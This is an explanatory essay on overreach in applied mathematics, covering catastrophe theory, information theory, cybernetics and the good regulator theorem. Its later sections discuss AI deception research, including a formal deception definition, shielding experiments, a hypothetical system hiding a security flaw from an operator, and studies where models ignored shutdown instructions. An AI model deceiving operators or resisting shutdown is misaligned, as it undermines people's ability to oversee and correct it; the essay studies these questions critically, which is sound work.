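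Two upward jumps are not much evidence for the theory, even though the story fits it. Oil prices also rose abruptly in 1973–74, and when a cause jumps, its effect can jump too, without any valley disappearing. The statistical methods have problems as well. The psychologist Stephen Guastello, another supporter of catastrophe theory, criticised one popular fitting method for having so many adjustable parameters that it tends to find cusps that are not there.

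In *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, Casetti (1997) blamed much of the hostility to catastrophe theory on simplistic models not designed for statistical testing. That explains the hostility better than the idea that cusp models are inherently untestable.

### Thom's concession

Zeeman and Thom responded to the critics very differently. In 1983 Thom wrote that the criticism of the models' "pragmatic inadequacy" had been "in essence well founded". In later interviews he said that almost a year before the American attacks he had admitted that the theory failed to predict. He had told Zeeman that getting numerical results from the theory would be little short of miraculous. He said he knew of no numerical model based on it that had produced anything interesting, though there might be some in statistics, which he had not looked into.

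Thom also described a setback to his larger programme, for which he had assumed that almost all dynamical systems are structurally stable, so that a slight change leaves their behaviour qualitatively the same. This is true in two dimensions, but mathematicians found that it fails in four. Thom said this wrecked the theory's foundations. That seems too harsh on the elementary theory, whose theorem about potentials is still true, but the failure undermines the hope of extending the same approach to every kind of system.

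Thom did not accept that a theory must predict to be worthwhile. When critics told him he was offering only a metaphor, he took it as a compliment, because he thought a metaphor was progress where there had been nothing before. Boutot (1993) defends a similar position in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*. He grants that the practical results were limited but values the theory as a philosophy of nature, concerned more with understanding reality than with acting on it.

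Part of the disagreement was about what science is for. In an earlier critique, *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), Sussmann described his view of science as "neo-positivist, Popperian", meaning roughly that theories should face tests they could fail. Because of this view, he left out almost all of Thom's applied work.

A metaphor can be useful, as hysteresis was when it gave Zeeman a checkable prediction about nesting fish. But Thom said in the interviews that all analogies are true provided they make sense semantically. If so, no observation of fish could count against the analogy. By defending the theory this way, Thom conceded much of what Sussmann and Zahler had said about relabelling.

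### Where the critics went too far

Zeeman conceded almost nothing. In a 1994 letter, printed in Atiyah and colleagues' *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, he claimed "hundreds of successful scientific applications" but named none. He said experimenters had confirmed several of his predictions. He blamed the controversy on a handful of critics, none of them scientists, who in his view knew too little of the science and only partly understood the mathematics.

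He also pointed out that the mathematics was rigorous and that his own book contained a complete proof of the classification for up to five controls. This fairly answered the criticism of rigour in the article he was replying to, but it does not answer the objections about prisons and wars, because a proof of the classification is not evidence that a prison has a potential function.

Other defenders had better points. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, complained that Zahler and Sussmann's article in Nature contained many errors and misquotations. In one of his examples, they had criticised the first instalment of a model of how proteins lose their shape without knowing about two later papers. According to Poston, those papers had already dealt with every objection that did not depend on misrepresentation.

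Terence Oliva and Christopher Capdeville argued in 1980 that the critics were rejecting the valuable parts of catastrophe theory along with the bad ones. Rosser mostly agrees. He dismisses as petty the complaint that some important papers first appeared in conference proceedings without peer review. Where a paper was published doesn't affect whether its bridging assumptions are true.

The critics' worst mistake was about economics. Zeeman's stock-market model included chartists, who follow past price trends. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because these traders did not have rational expectations, meaning they did not make the best possible forecasts from the available information. Many economists in 1977 would have agreed. But in 1986 the financial economist Fischer Black argued that some investors trade on noise as if it were information, and in October 1987 American share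 prices fell 22 percent in a day. Models with different kinds of trader are now common.

The economist Roy Weintraub objected in 1983 that chartists would need upward-sloping demand curves, meaning that they would buy more of a share simply because it cost more. Rosser replies that Weintraub confused the slope of the demand curve with a shift in it. When a rising price makes chartists expect further rises, they want more shares at every price, so the whole curve shifts.

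Rosser concludes that a historical wrong has been righted. I would give Zeeman slightly less credit. Later economists took up his idea that the balance between two types of trader affects stability, but few of their models use a cusp.

### Folds under other names

Ecology has some of the best evidence that the backlash went too far. Donald Ludwig, Dixon Jones and C. S. Holling modelled outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips the needles from Canadian forests, in 1978. In simplified units, the number of caterpillars *x* obeys

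d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*q*) − *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

The first term is the growth of the caterpillar population, which slows as foliage runs out. The second is the rate at which birds eat caterpillars. Birds mostly ignore them when they are rare, and can eat only so many when they are common. The unit of *x* is the population at which birds eat at half their maximum rate.

With *q* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the population can stay constant at about 0.68, 2 or 7.32, though the middle value is unstable. As the forest matures, *r* rises while *q* stays the same. When *r* passes about 0.56, the low equilibrium disappears and the population rises to the high one. The outbreak continues until *r* falls below about 0.38.

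This model avoids most of the objections to the dog and prison models. Ecologists can count caterpillars and study how much birds eat. Caterpillars multiply much faster than trees grow, so it makes sense to treat the forest as a slowly changing control. The model has one fast variable, so a potential exists automatically. Most importantly, the jump follows from assumptions about growth and predation that ecologists can test separately, so nobody had to assume a cusp.

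Rosser also cites Carl Walters's 1986 model of trout in the Great Lakes, which explored how to catch as many fish as possible without causing a collapse. He says the model refutes the claim that catastrophe theory has no practical application. It does refute that absolute claim, but studying a policy with a model doesn't show that the policy worked.

Many later researchers stopped using the name "catastrophe theory". In 2003 Florian Wagener studied pollution in a lake with more than one possible long-run state. Rosser notes that Wagener never mentions the theory, even though one of his conditions is a type of cusp described in Thom's book. Marten Scheffer's *Critical Transitions in Nature and Society* (2009) describes disturbances that push a system out of a "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which it would return to the same stable state. The term is usually credited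 to Thom, according to *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014).

Engineering needed no such rehabilitation. Even Zahler and Sussmann accepted that catastrophe theory could work in structural mechanics.

### A cusp model of AI risk

Someone could easily write a cusp model of people losing control of AI. In such a model, *x* might be how far AI systems act against their operators, *a* how capable they are, and *b* how much autonomy they have. The model would predict that a small increase in capability could cause a sudden loss of control, and that undoing the increase would not restore control. This may be true, but someone who chose a cusp because they already feared a sudden and irreversible loss of control would have learned nothing new from the model.

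Most of the old objections apply. Companies, governments and AI systems all react to one another. A potential requires their influences on one another to be symmetrical, and there is no reason to expect that they are. Autonomy could be measured by how long a system works unsupervised or by how many accounts it can use, and the two measures might rank a pair of systems in opposite orders, as the two ways of counting sickness did for the weeks at Gartree. If the modeller replaced capability with the calendar year, Guckenheimer's objection would apply too.

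A model of how a neural network learns would have a better starting point. In the simplest kind of training, the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, move downhill on a function that measures its errors on a fixed set of data. That function is a potential, and the developers chose it, so nobody needs to argue that it exists.

However, such a model can fail Thom's other main condition, that the potential be generic. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight, *u*, and then by another, *w*. Doubling *u* and halving *w* leaves every output the same, so the best settings form a curve instead of a single point, and no small change to the data removes the curve. Developers can remove it by adding a penalty for large weights, but real networks have many other redundancies. Anyone using Thom's list would have to show that none of these redundancies matters.

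## Technical words with everyday meanings: information theory and cybernetics

Information theory and cybernetics gave exact technical meanings to ordinary words such as "information" and "control". Both worked well in engineering, but people in other fields misapplied them when they used the words with their everyday meanings and forgot the conditions of the theorems.

### Information without meaning

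Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published his theory of communication in 1948. His problem was how to reproduce at one place a message that someone had selected at another. The sender chooses from a set of possible messages, each with a known probability. If these are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy of the source is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Entropy, *H*, is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A smoke alarm that sounds on one day in a thousand has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits per day, because its silence is almost certain. *H* is roughly the smallest average number of binary digits per message that a sender needs when encoding many messages together.

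The alarm matters far more than the coin, but entropy does not measure importance. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, the mathematician Warren Weaver warned readers of Shannon's theory not to confuse information with meaning. A meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. Shannon left meaning out on purpose, because a telephone line has to carry love letters and shopping lists equally well, and the engineer who designs it doesn't know what people will say over it.

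### Half a bit per use

MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* describes a noisy disk drive that flips each bit with a fixed probability. Suppose it flips 11 percent of bits, independently. The obvious remedy is to store every bit three times and take a majority vote, which cuts the error rate to 3.4 percent. Five copies cut it to 1.1 percent. But bringing the error rate closer to zero this way takes more and more copies, so the amount of data stored per bit of disk space also falls towards zero. An engineer in 1947 could reasonably have thought that every noisy channel had this tradeoff.

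Shannon proved that it isn't. MIT's *18.310 lecture notes* give his theorem for this channel, whose capacity is 1 − *H*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of a flip and *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.11, the two terms are about 0.35 and 0.15, so the capacity is about half a bit per use. At any rate below this, some code makes the chance of error as small as the user likes if the blocks of data are long enough. The chance of decoding a block correctly goes to zero as the blocks get longer if the rate is above capacity, whatever the code.

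A rough count shows why the limit is about 500 bits in 1,000 uses. A stored block of 1,000 bits typically comes back with about 110 of them flipped, so it can turn into any of roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ others. Only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ blocks exist, so we can store about 2⁵⁰⁰ different messages before the blocks they can turn into start to overlap. It was harder to prove that codes can get close to this limit. Shannon did so indirectly, without constructing a practical code. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, adds that near-perfect transmission requires complicated encoding and a long delay.

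The figure of one half is not obvious from the definitions. Pierce, who worked with Shannon at Bell Labs, wrote that entropy and capacity are important because a theorem relates them. Applying the theorem still requires bridging assumptions, such as that bits flip independently. That assumption fails when a scratch on a disk damages neighbouring bits together. Pierce also conceded that the probabilities of English text do not exist in any precise sense, though he thought Shannon's model described message sources well. Engineers can check assumptions about a channel by measuring how often errors occur and whether they cluster.

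### The bandwagon

In December 1953, Fortune magazine introduced information theory to the public and suggested that it might rank with relativity and quantum theory. According to *TMI*, a chapter about Shannon's fame, Shannon read a draft and asked for a more modest opening, but the magazine kept the comparison. By 1955, an engineering newsletter had published an editorial on whether the field should extend to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

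Some of the new work only borrowed vocabulary. One paper observed that "birds clearly have the problem of communicating in the presence of noise" and suggested that information theory might lead to new field experiments. That is a reason to do an experiment, but it is not a result. Other researchers estimated how many bits per second the eye and ear handle. Pierce objected that in these cases nature has already fixed the encoding, and nobody knows the details of the source or the destination, so Shannon's theorem about choosing a good code is of little use. Information theory also ignores meaning, which can matter a lot in biology. An entropy calculated from the frequencies of the four letters in DNA stays the same if someone shuffles the letters, though the shuffled DNA would be useless to the organism.

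Shannon responded to the enthusiasm in 1956 with a short editorial, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and that its basic results had a very specific purpose, not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics. He expected many of its concepts to be useful in those fields, but wrote that applying them was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and would take slow work on hypotheses and experiments. He also asked other information theorists to publish fewer and better papers. One of them, Robert Fano, blamed the theory's name, which he and Shannon both disliked, because the theory is about the transmission of information, not information itself.

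Some work met Shannon's standard. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that the time people take to respond to one of several lights rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of lights, as if they processed information at a fixed rate. Experiments could show this hypothesis to be wrong, and in some conditions they did. When J. A. Leonard replaced the lights with vibrations under the fingers that had to respond, adding choices made almost no difference to response time.

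In economics, John Kelly of Bell Labs proved a new theorem in 1956. Suppose that a gambler gets tips on even-money bets over a line that is wrong 11 percent of the time. If she stakes a fixed fraction of her money on each bet, it grows fastest in the long run when that fraction is 78 percent, doubling about once every two bets. This growth rate, half a doubling per bet, equals the capacity of the line. The theorem doesn't settle whether she should want the fastest long-run growth, and economists have disagreed about that.

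Shannon's warning did not rule out every ambitious application. Weaver thought the theory would contribute to translation and that statistics could help with the study of meaning. In 1973, Pierce reported that linguists had rejected statistical models of language. Developers now train language models to predict text and score them with a quantity closely related to Shannon's entropy, and these models produce excellent translations. Weaver's guess has held up better than the linguists' rejection, but it took decades of building and testing to show this.

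### Feedback and the cat's leg

Cybernetics began with feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its actual and desired states and acts to reduce it, as someone does when adjusting a shower. Suppose the water is 10 degrees too cold and each adjustment changes its temperature by *k* times the gap, so the new gap is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, the gap shrinks to 5 degrees and then 2.5. With *k* = 1.5, the water becomes 5 degrees too hot and then 2.5 too cold, but it still settles. With *k* = 2.5, it becomes 15 degrees too hot and then 22.5 too cold, and each correction widens the gap. Engineers call this oscillation "hunting".

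The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on the control of anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, he took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman. Cybernetics was meant to study control and communication in animals and machines with the same mathematics.

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener describes an experiment that shows the programme at its best. In 1946, he and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap set off rhythmic contractions. They measured how single pulses travelled through the nerves and muscle, then calculated the rhythm with a method that engineers used for oscillations in feedback-controlled machines. The calculated rhythm was 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rhythms ranged from 7 to 30, but mostly fell between about 12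 and 17.

Wiener called this agreement excellent, which overstates it given the spread. He and Rosenblueth had also switched to a logarithmic scale because the circuit seemed simpler on it. Still, the calculation used measurements of single pulses, and it could have come out at 2 or 100. They put off publishing until they had repeated the work, and Wiener noted that the new experiments might refute their result.

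Starting in 1946, the Josiah Macy Foundation brought engineers, neurologists, psychologists and anthropologists together in New York for two-day meetings of about twenty people. They met partly to find a common vocabulary, as had participants at an earlier meeting in Princeton. Wiener wrote that the engineers' language had already become "contaminated" with terms from psychology and neurophysiology.

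Shared words and diagrams helped people notice similar problems, but they also made weak analogies look strong. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch designed a device that scanned letters at several magnifications to help blind people read print by ear. A colleague saw the diagram and asked whether it showed a layer of the visual cortex. McCulloch and Walter Pitts then developed a theory that the cortex scans in the same way, with each sweep taking about a tenth of a second. Wiener pointed out that this matches the brain's alpha rhythm. The match is much weaker evidence than the cat experiment, because many unrelated processes in a brain could take about a tenth of a second.

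### All possible machines

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had an even broader aim. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he presented cybernetics as a theory of all possible machines, including those nobody had built. He thought it related to real machines as geometry relates to real objects.

Ashby's best-known result is the law of requisite variety. Suppose a regulator faces nine possible disturbances and has three possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then occur for at most three disturbances, one for each response, so the regulator can't reduce the nine disturbances to fewer than three outcomes.

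The management theorist Stafford Beer applied the law to companies, and people often summarise it as a rule that a controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls. This leaves out the condition about different outcomes. A roof is a single response that keeps out rain, hail and snow, so the condition fails and the limit does not apply. Someone who uses the law to argue that human overseers can't control a more complicated AI would have to show that no single measure, such as cutting off the power, works against many different AI behaviours.

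A theorem about all machines also can't distinguish safe machines from dangerous ones unless they differ in whether they meet one of its conditions. The good regulator theorem, which Ashby later proved with Roger Conant, has the same problem, as does the free energy principle, a more recent theory of living things.

### Wiener's doubts about society

The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged Wiener to spend much of his time applying cybernetics to social problems. He agreed that communication and feedback hold societies together, but he declined because good statistics need long runs of data collected under constant conditions, and social conditions don't stay constant. For example, he saw no great use in combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, which changed how people made steel.

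Later in the book he added that social scientists disturb what they study. An investigation of the stock market, for example, is likely to upset the market. He called some of his friends' hopes for the social use of his ideas false, and described their mistake: "From believing this necessary, they come to believe it possible."

Wiener did not always follow his own advice. After explaining why numbers about society are unreliable, he proposed in the same chapter to measure a group's autonomy by comparing the number of decisions that enter it from outside with the number made inside it. This quantification is spurious because he gave no way to count decisions. A family's choice of a restaurant, a table and a time could count as one decision or three, and the measured autonomy would change accordingly.

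Others were less cautious than Wiener about applying cybernetics to society. Geyer and van der Zouwen (1994), in *Norbert Wiener and the Social Sciences*, discuss sociologists and political scientists whom his ideas inspired. The historian Ronald Kline, in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), describes how cybernetics later lost its standing in American science, while talk of "information" spread. A 16,695-page international encyclopedia of the social sciences published in 2001 had articles on "Cyborg" and "Sociocybernetics" but none on Wiener or cybernetics. Stichweh, in *Automaten*, takes the omission as a sign of how far the tradition had passed into history.

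As with catastrophe theory, the name "cybernetics" fell out of use faster than the mathematics. Control engineers still calculate whether a feedback loop will settle or oscillate. Biologists use feedback to explain how bodies regulate hormones and how cells regulate genes. Today's neural networks descend from the simplified nerve cells that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943. In all these fields, people can measure or build the parts of the loop, which nobody could do for a society.

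Wiener's most important remarks on AI alignment contained no mathematics. In a chapter added in 1961, he warned that learning machines follow instructions literally, like the magic in folk tales. Anyone who programs a machine to win a war must specify what winning means, because the machine will not allow for unstated exceptions. He also doubted that people could rely on turning a dangerous machine off, since they might not realise in time that they needed to.

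### A program called UNDERSTAND

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked computer scientists' use of "wishful mnemonics", labels that describe what a programmer hopes a program does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what they need to show. McDermott proposed that the researcher call it G0034 instead, and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

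McDermott also ridiculed researchers who treat a list of their first program's faults as a finished second program. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes himself. McDermott ended by saying he had faith that other fields had equally bad faults.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extended the criticism to tests of AI. When programs beat people on datasets named for "question answering" or "reading comprehension", headlines announced that computers read better than people. Mitchell argued that the datasets tested only narrow versions of these skills, and that programs could exploit statistical shortcuts in them. AI systems have improved enormously since then, so a name that was once wishful can become accurate. Renaming a program stops its name from counting as evidence that it has an ability,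 but doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

### Deception without the word

McDermott's remedy also works on definitions. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a formal definition of deception that refers only to behaviour. In the table, S is the possible deceiver, T is the target, and φ is a statement that is true or false. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation.

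| Original word | Neutral symbol | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes φ | G1 | The agent acts as if it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false |
| Intends an outcome | G2 | If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to use a given alternative policy |
| Deceives T about φ | G3 | S has G2 for T's decision; T has G1 for φ; φ is false; S does not have G1 for φ |

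Their first example is a game in which S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which, but T doesn't. S defends or retreats, then T decides whether to attack. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone.

In the solution that Sahbane and colleagues study, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending and would get 1 by retreating. T always leaves a defender alone, which is the right choice 90 percent of the time. When S is weak, T acts as if S were strong, and S would have retreated if T were guaranteed not to attack. All the conditions for G3 hold, and most people would agree that the weak S is bluffing.

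The neutral symbols make two oddities easier to notice. A weak S has observed that it is weak, but it does not have G1 for "S is weak", because it would defend either way. In the original words, S does not believe something it has just seen. The second oddity arises if an AI system hides a security flaw from an operator who would have released the system anyway. Her decision doesn't depend on the flaw, so she does not have G1 for "there is no flaw", and the system has not "deceived" her about it, although most people would say that it had.

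But the definition has consequences that don't depend on what G3 is called. A program can check every situation in a small game for G3. Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing it. One trains S as if its actions could not influence T, and the other, called shielding, rejects any policy that fails the check. Both worked in the first game. In a second game, S could score only by telling T something useful, though it could sometimes gain more by misleading T. S learned nothing there when trained as if it had no influence, while shielding left it with the best honest policy. The result shows that removing all of S's influence on T also removes honest help.

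Concluding that shielding makes a chatbot honest would be overreach. Sahbane and colleagues call their examples simplistic and warn that checking every situation may be infeasible in realistic examples. The conclusion would also require an argument that G3 covers the kinds of deception people care about, and the operator's case suggests that it doesn't. Channel capacity requires no such argument, because a drive that flips 11 percent of its bits would still store half a bit per use if engineers renamed "information" G7.

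Researchers can also apply the renaming test to experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. In some of these studies, researchers told a model both to finish a task and to let itself be shut down, and it sometimes finished the task. The paper proposes giving models an equally contradictory pair of instructions about which dessert to recommend. If models are just as inconsistent about desserts, their inconsistency about shutdown is poor evidence of a drive to avoid it. However, a model that ignores a shutdown command would still be dangerous, even if it ignored instructions about desserts for the same reason.

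## A theorem and its title: the good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem is correct, but it proves much less than its title claims. It comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by the engineer Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who also stated the law of requisite variety. Engineers had treated building a model as one way among several to control a system, but Conant and Ashby concluded that it was necessary. They added that nobody could any longer question whether the brain models its environment: "it must". Later researchers have proved better theorems on the subject, but only by changing what "model" means.

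### Keeping an outcome steady

The theorem has three variables. *S* is the state of the system, such as the temperature outside a house, and each state has a fixed probability. *R* is the regulator's action. *Z* is the outcome, which *S* and *R* together determine. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby first described good regulation as keeping *Z* within a set of good outcomes. A hunter regulates well if the shot hits the pheasant whatever the wind, the light and the angle of its flight. For the theorem, however, they defined the best regulator as one that makes the Shannon entropy *H*(*Z*) as small as possible. This entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. Entropy has the advantage of working for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net.

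Suppose a room has a gas heater and an electric heater, each of which adds 10 degrees to the outside temperature. Opening a door to the corridor always brings the room to 20 degrees. The outside temperature is 0 degrees on half of all nights and 10 degrees on the other half. The table shows the room's temperature.

| Outside | No heater | Gas | Electric | Both heaters | Corridor door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
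| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

A regulator that runs both heaters on the colder nights and one on the milder nights keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero. But the entropy is also zero for a regulator that keeps the room at 10 degrees by running one heater on the colder nights and none on the milder ones. Both regulators are optimal by this definition. Perhaps Conant and Ashby thought that holding an outcome steady was the hard part and that where to hold it was a matter of choice. Thobani mentions this reading in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*.

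### The proof

The key step is to show that an optimal regulator never takes two actions in the same state if they lead to different outcomes. Suppose a regulator runs one heater on 10-degree nights, but on 0-degree nights tosses a coin to decide between one heater and both. The room is then at 20 degrees on three nights in four and at 10 degrees on the fourth, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator runs both heaters on three-quarters of the colder nights, the entropy falls to 0.54 bits, and if it runs both on all of them, the entropy falls to zero. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy, so a regulator that can still do this is not optimal.

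An optimal regulator can still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, such as running the gas or the electric heater on a 10-degree night. Conant and Ashby called such regulators "unnecessarily complex" and excluded them. Each remaining regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*. Conant and Ashby meant only this when they called the regulator a model of the system.

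But a function can give the same answer for every input. A regulator that opens the corridor door every night achieves zero entropy without any randomness, so it is one of the simplest optimal regulators. A brick that props the door open could replace it. The brick counts as a model of the weather, though it carries no information about the weather. Conant and Ashby say in their abstract that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, but the brick is not, because an isomorphism would need a different action for each state.

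Thobani gives a similar example from golf. If the ground slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, a putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, but its angle is not a model of where the hole is.

### Comparing the title with the theorem

One way to test a title is to replace each of its important words with what the theorem assumes or proves.

| In the title | In the theorem |
| --- | --- |
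| Every | Only those without unnecessary randomness |
| Good | Makes the outcome vary as little as possible, even if the outcome is bad |
| Regulator of a system | Chooses its action with perfect knowledge of the system's state |
| Model | Takes one definite action in each state, possibly the same one every time |

With these replacements, the title becomes something like "Regulators that minimise variation and avoid needless randomness take one action per state", which few people would cite as proof that brains model the world.

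Conant and Ashby warned that "isomorphism" has so many possible definitions that someone could make almost any assertion true, including the title of their own paper, by adjusting the definition. They believed their definition was still natural enough to justify a theorem.

A thermostat, probably the most familiar regulator, is a good test of the title. Suppose one turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. It measures only the room temperature, so when it is 5 degrees outside, the heating is sometimes on and sometimes off. If *S* is the outside temperature, then *R* is not a function of *S*, and the thermostat is not a model even in the theorem's weak sense.

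This does not refute the theorem, because the thermostat is not optimal. It lets the room drift between 18 and 20 degrees, while a regulator that knew the weather could in principle hold it steadier. Conant and Ashby called control that reacts only after an error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They contrasted it with a cow, whose skin senses cold air and triggers a response before its blood cools. But a title that begins with "every good regulator" should cover thermostats too.

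We can bring the thermostat back under the theorem by counting the room's current temperature as part of *S*. A thermostat with a single threshold at 19 degrees is then a function of *S*, and its "model" of the house consists of whether the room is below 19 degrees.

### Critics and believers

The mathematician John Baez tried to work through the paper for a blog post in 2016 and got stuck. He complained that it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, so he stated his own guess at its core.

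John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. He argued that the title's claim is false if "model" has its usual meaning of something that reconstructs a system's variables or structure from information about them. He also found that Conant and Ashby changed the problem without saying so. They introduced a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but their proof gives it direct access to *S*. The regulator then has nothing to reconstruct, and one that just copied *S* would count as a model.

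Both critics were right, but many researchers had already taken the title as an accurate summary of the theorem. Thobani lists examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics. In one, the psychologist Martin Seligman and three colleagues wrote in 2013 that the brain must "build and use" a model of its environment to regulate its interactions well, but the theorem does not show that a regulator builds or uses one.

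The most ambitious example is Mick Ashby's *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2019), which states that Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved the claim in their title and makes that claim one of nine requirements for an effective and ethical regulator. The paper uses these requirements to classify any system, from a voting machine to a superintelligence, as ethically adequate, inadequate or undecidable. A regulator that has to rank its options probably does need an accurate model, as the paper requires, but the theorem cannot establish this, because a propped-open door satisfies it.

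Mick Ashby also defined a regulator's effectiveness as purpose × truth × variety × predictability × intelligence × influence, with each factor between 0 and 1. The formula has the same form as trust = honesty × competence. He concedes in the paper that nobody can calculate meaningful values to compare different systems.

Control theorists developed a stricter result called the internal model principle. It is commonly stated as the claim that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment. An explanatory post, *The Internal Model Principle*, describes that statement as a sentence "where every word needs a footnote". In the version that Thobani examined, different states of the environment must produce different states of the controller, which rules out the propped-open door. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring can still qualify, because each height of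 the ground compresses it to a different length, even though it cannot predict the next bump.

### Wentworth's conditions

Wentworth also proved a new theorem, in which the regulator has to store something that deserves to be called a model. Suppose a mountain guide reads a detailed forecast in the morning but can keep only a short note, and in the afternoon a client asks whether to go ahead with some plan. One possible client would cancel a picnic if the chance of rain were above 35 percent, so the note has to distinguish a chance of 30 percent from one of 40 percent. If every possible client drew the line at 50 percent, the note would only have to record which side of 50 the chance was on.

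Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility instead of entropy.
- It receives information in two batches and has to remember what it needs from the first.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The second batch can pose many different problems, so that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states changes the best decision in at least one of them.

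Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must correspond exactly to the probability of each state of the system, given the first batch of information. This is close to what most readers mean by a model, at least of the system's state. A propped-open door does not qualify because no fixed action is best for every problem. A thermostat's problem is the same every night, so the theorem does not apply to it.

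Wentworth's result holds only under very demanding conditions. A brain or neural network that makes good but imperfect decisions, or has more memory than it needs, fails at least one of them. Wentworth did not prove that such a system must store even approximately the right probabilities. Even a regulator that meets all the conditions may encode the probabilities in any form, so an engineer who looked inside might not recognise them.

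### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Artificial life researchers have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that applies to every good regulator, including these agents, but "model" now means a description that an observer can consistently apply.

"A 'Good Regulator Theorem' for Embodied Agents" assumes that an agent and its environment change in discrete steps without randomness. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if some of the good combinations form a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

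The thermostat with thresholds at 18 and 20 degrees shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each reading, the heating is either on at 18 or 19 degrees, or off at 19 or 20. The observer can therefore say that a thermostat with the heating on "believes" the room is at 18 or 19. One step later the room must be at 19 or 20. If the thermostat senses 20, it turns the heating off and now "believes" the room is at 19 or 20, which is consistent with the reading.

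Virgo and colleagues proved that every good regulator has such an interpretation, and that anything with a suitable interpretation is a good regulator. A heater stuck on has no suitable interpretation, because the temperature eventually leaves the good range. A doorstop does have one, but since it has only one state, it has a single belief that never changes. They call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, in which beliefs change with every clue. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must build a model first.

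The theorem answers the apparent counterexamples, but it comes close to relabelling. Virgo and colleagues write that the beliefs and goals are just the two sets of combinations "in disguise". Once we know which combinations the thermostat stays within, calling them beliefs doesn't help us predict anything more about it. The model also belongs partly to the observer, which would surprise a reader who expects it to be something inside the machine.

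### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes much more about the agent and proves something more substantial. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability *P*. The agent accepts any goal of up to *n* steps, including goals of the form "do this or that", and its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. A "world model" is an estimate of all the probabilities *P*.

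Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can estimate these probabilities just by watching which goals the agent chooses. Suppose that a robot's pushes open a stiff door 70 percent of the time. The observer tells it to push ten times and to bet beforehand on whether the door will open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. With *r* = 6, an ideal robot bets on "more than 6", which has a 65 percent chance. With *r* = 7, it bets on "at most 7", which has a 62 percent chance. From this switch alone, an observer who had never seen the door could infer that a push works between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. The general bound on the error is

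|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

where *P̂* is the estimate. If *P* is 0.5 and an agent is at least half as successful as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1.

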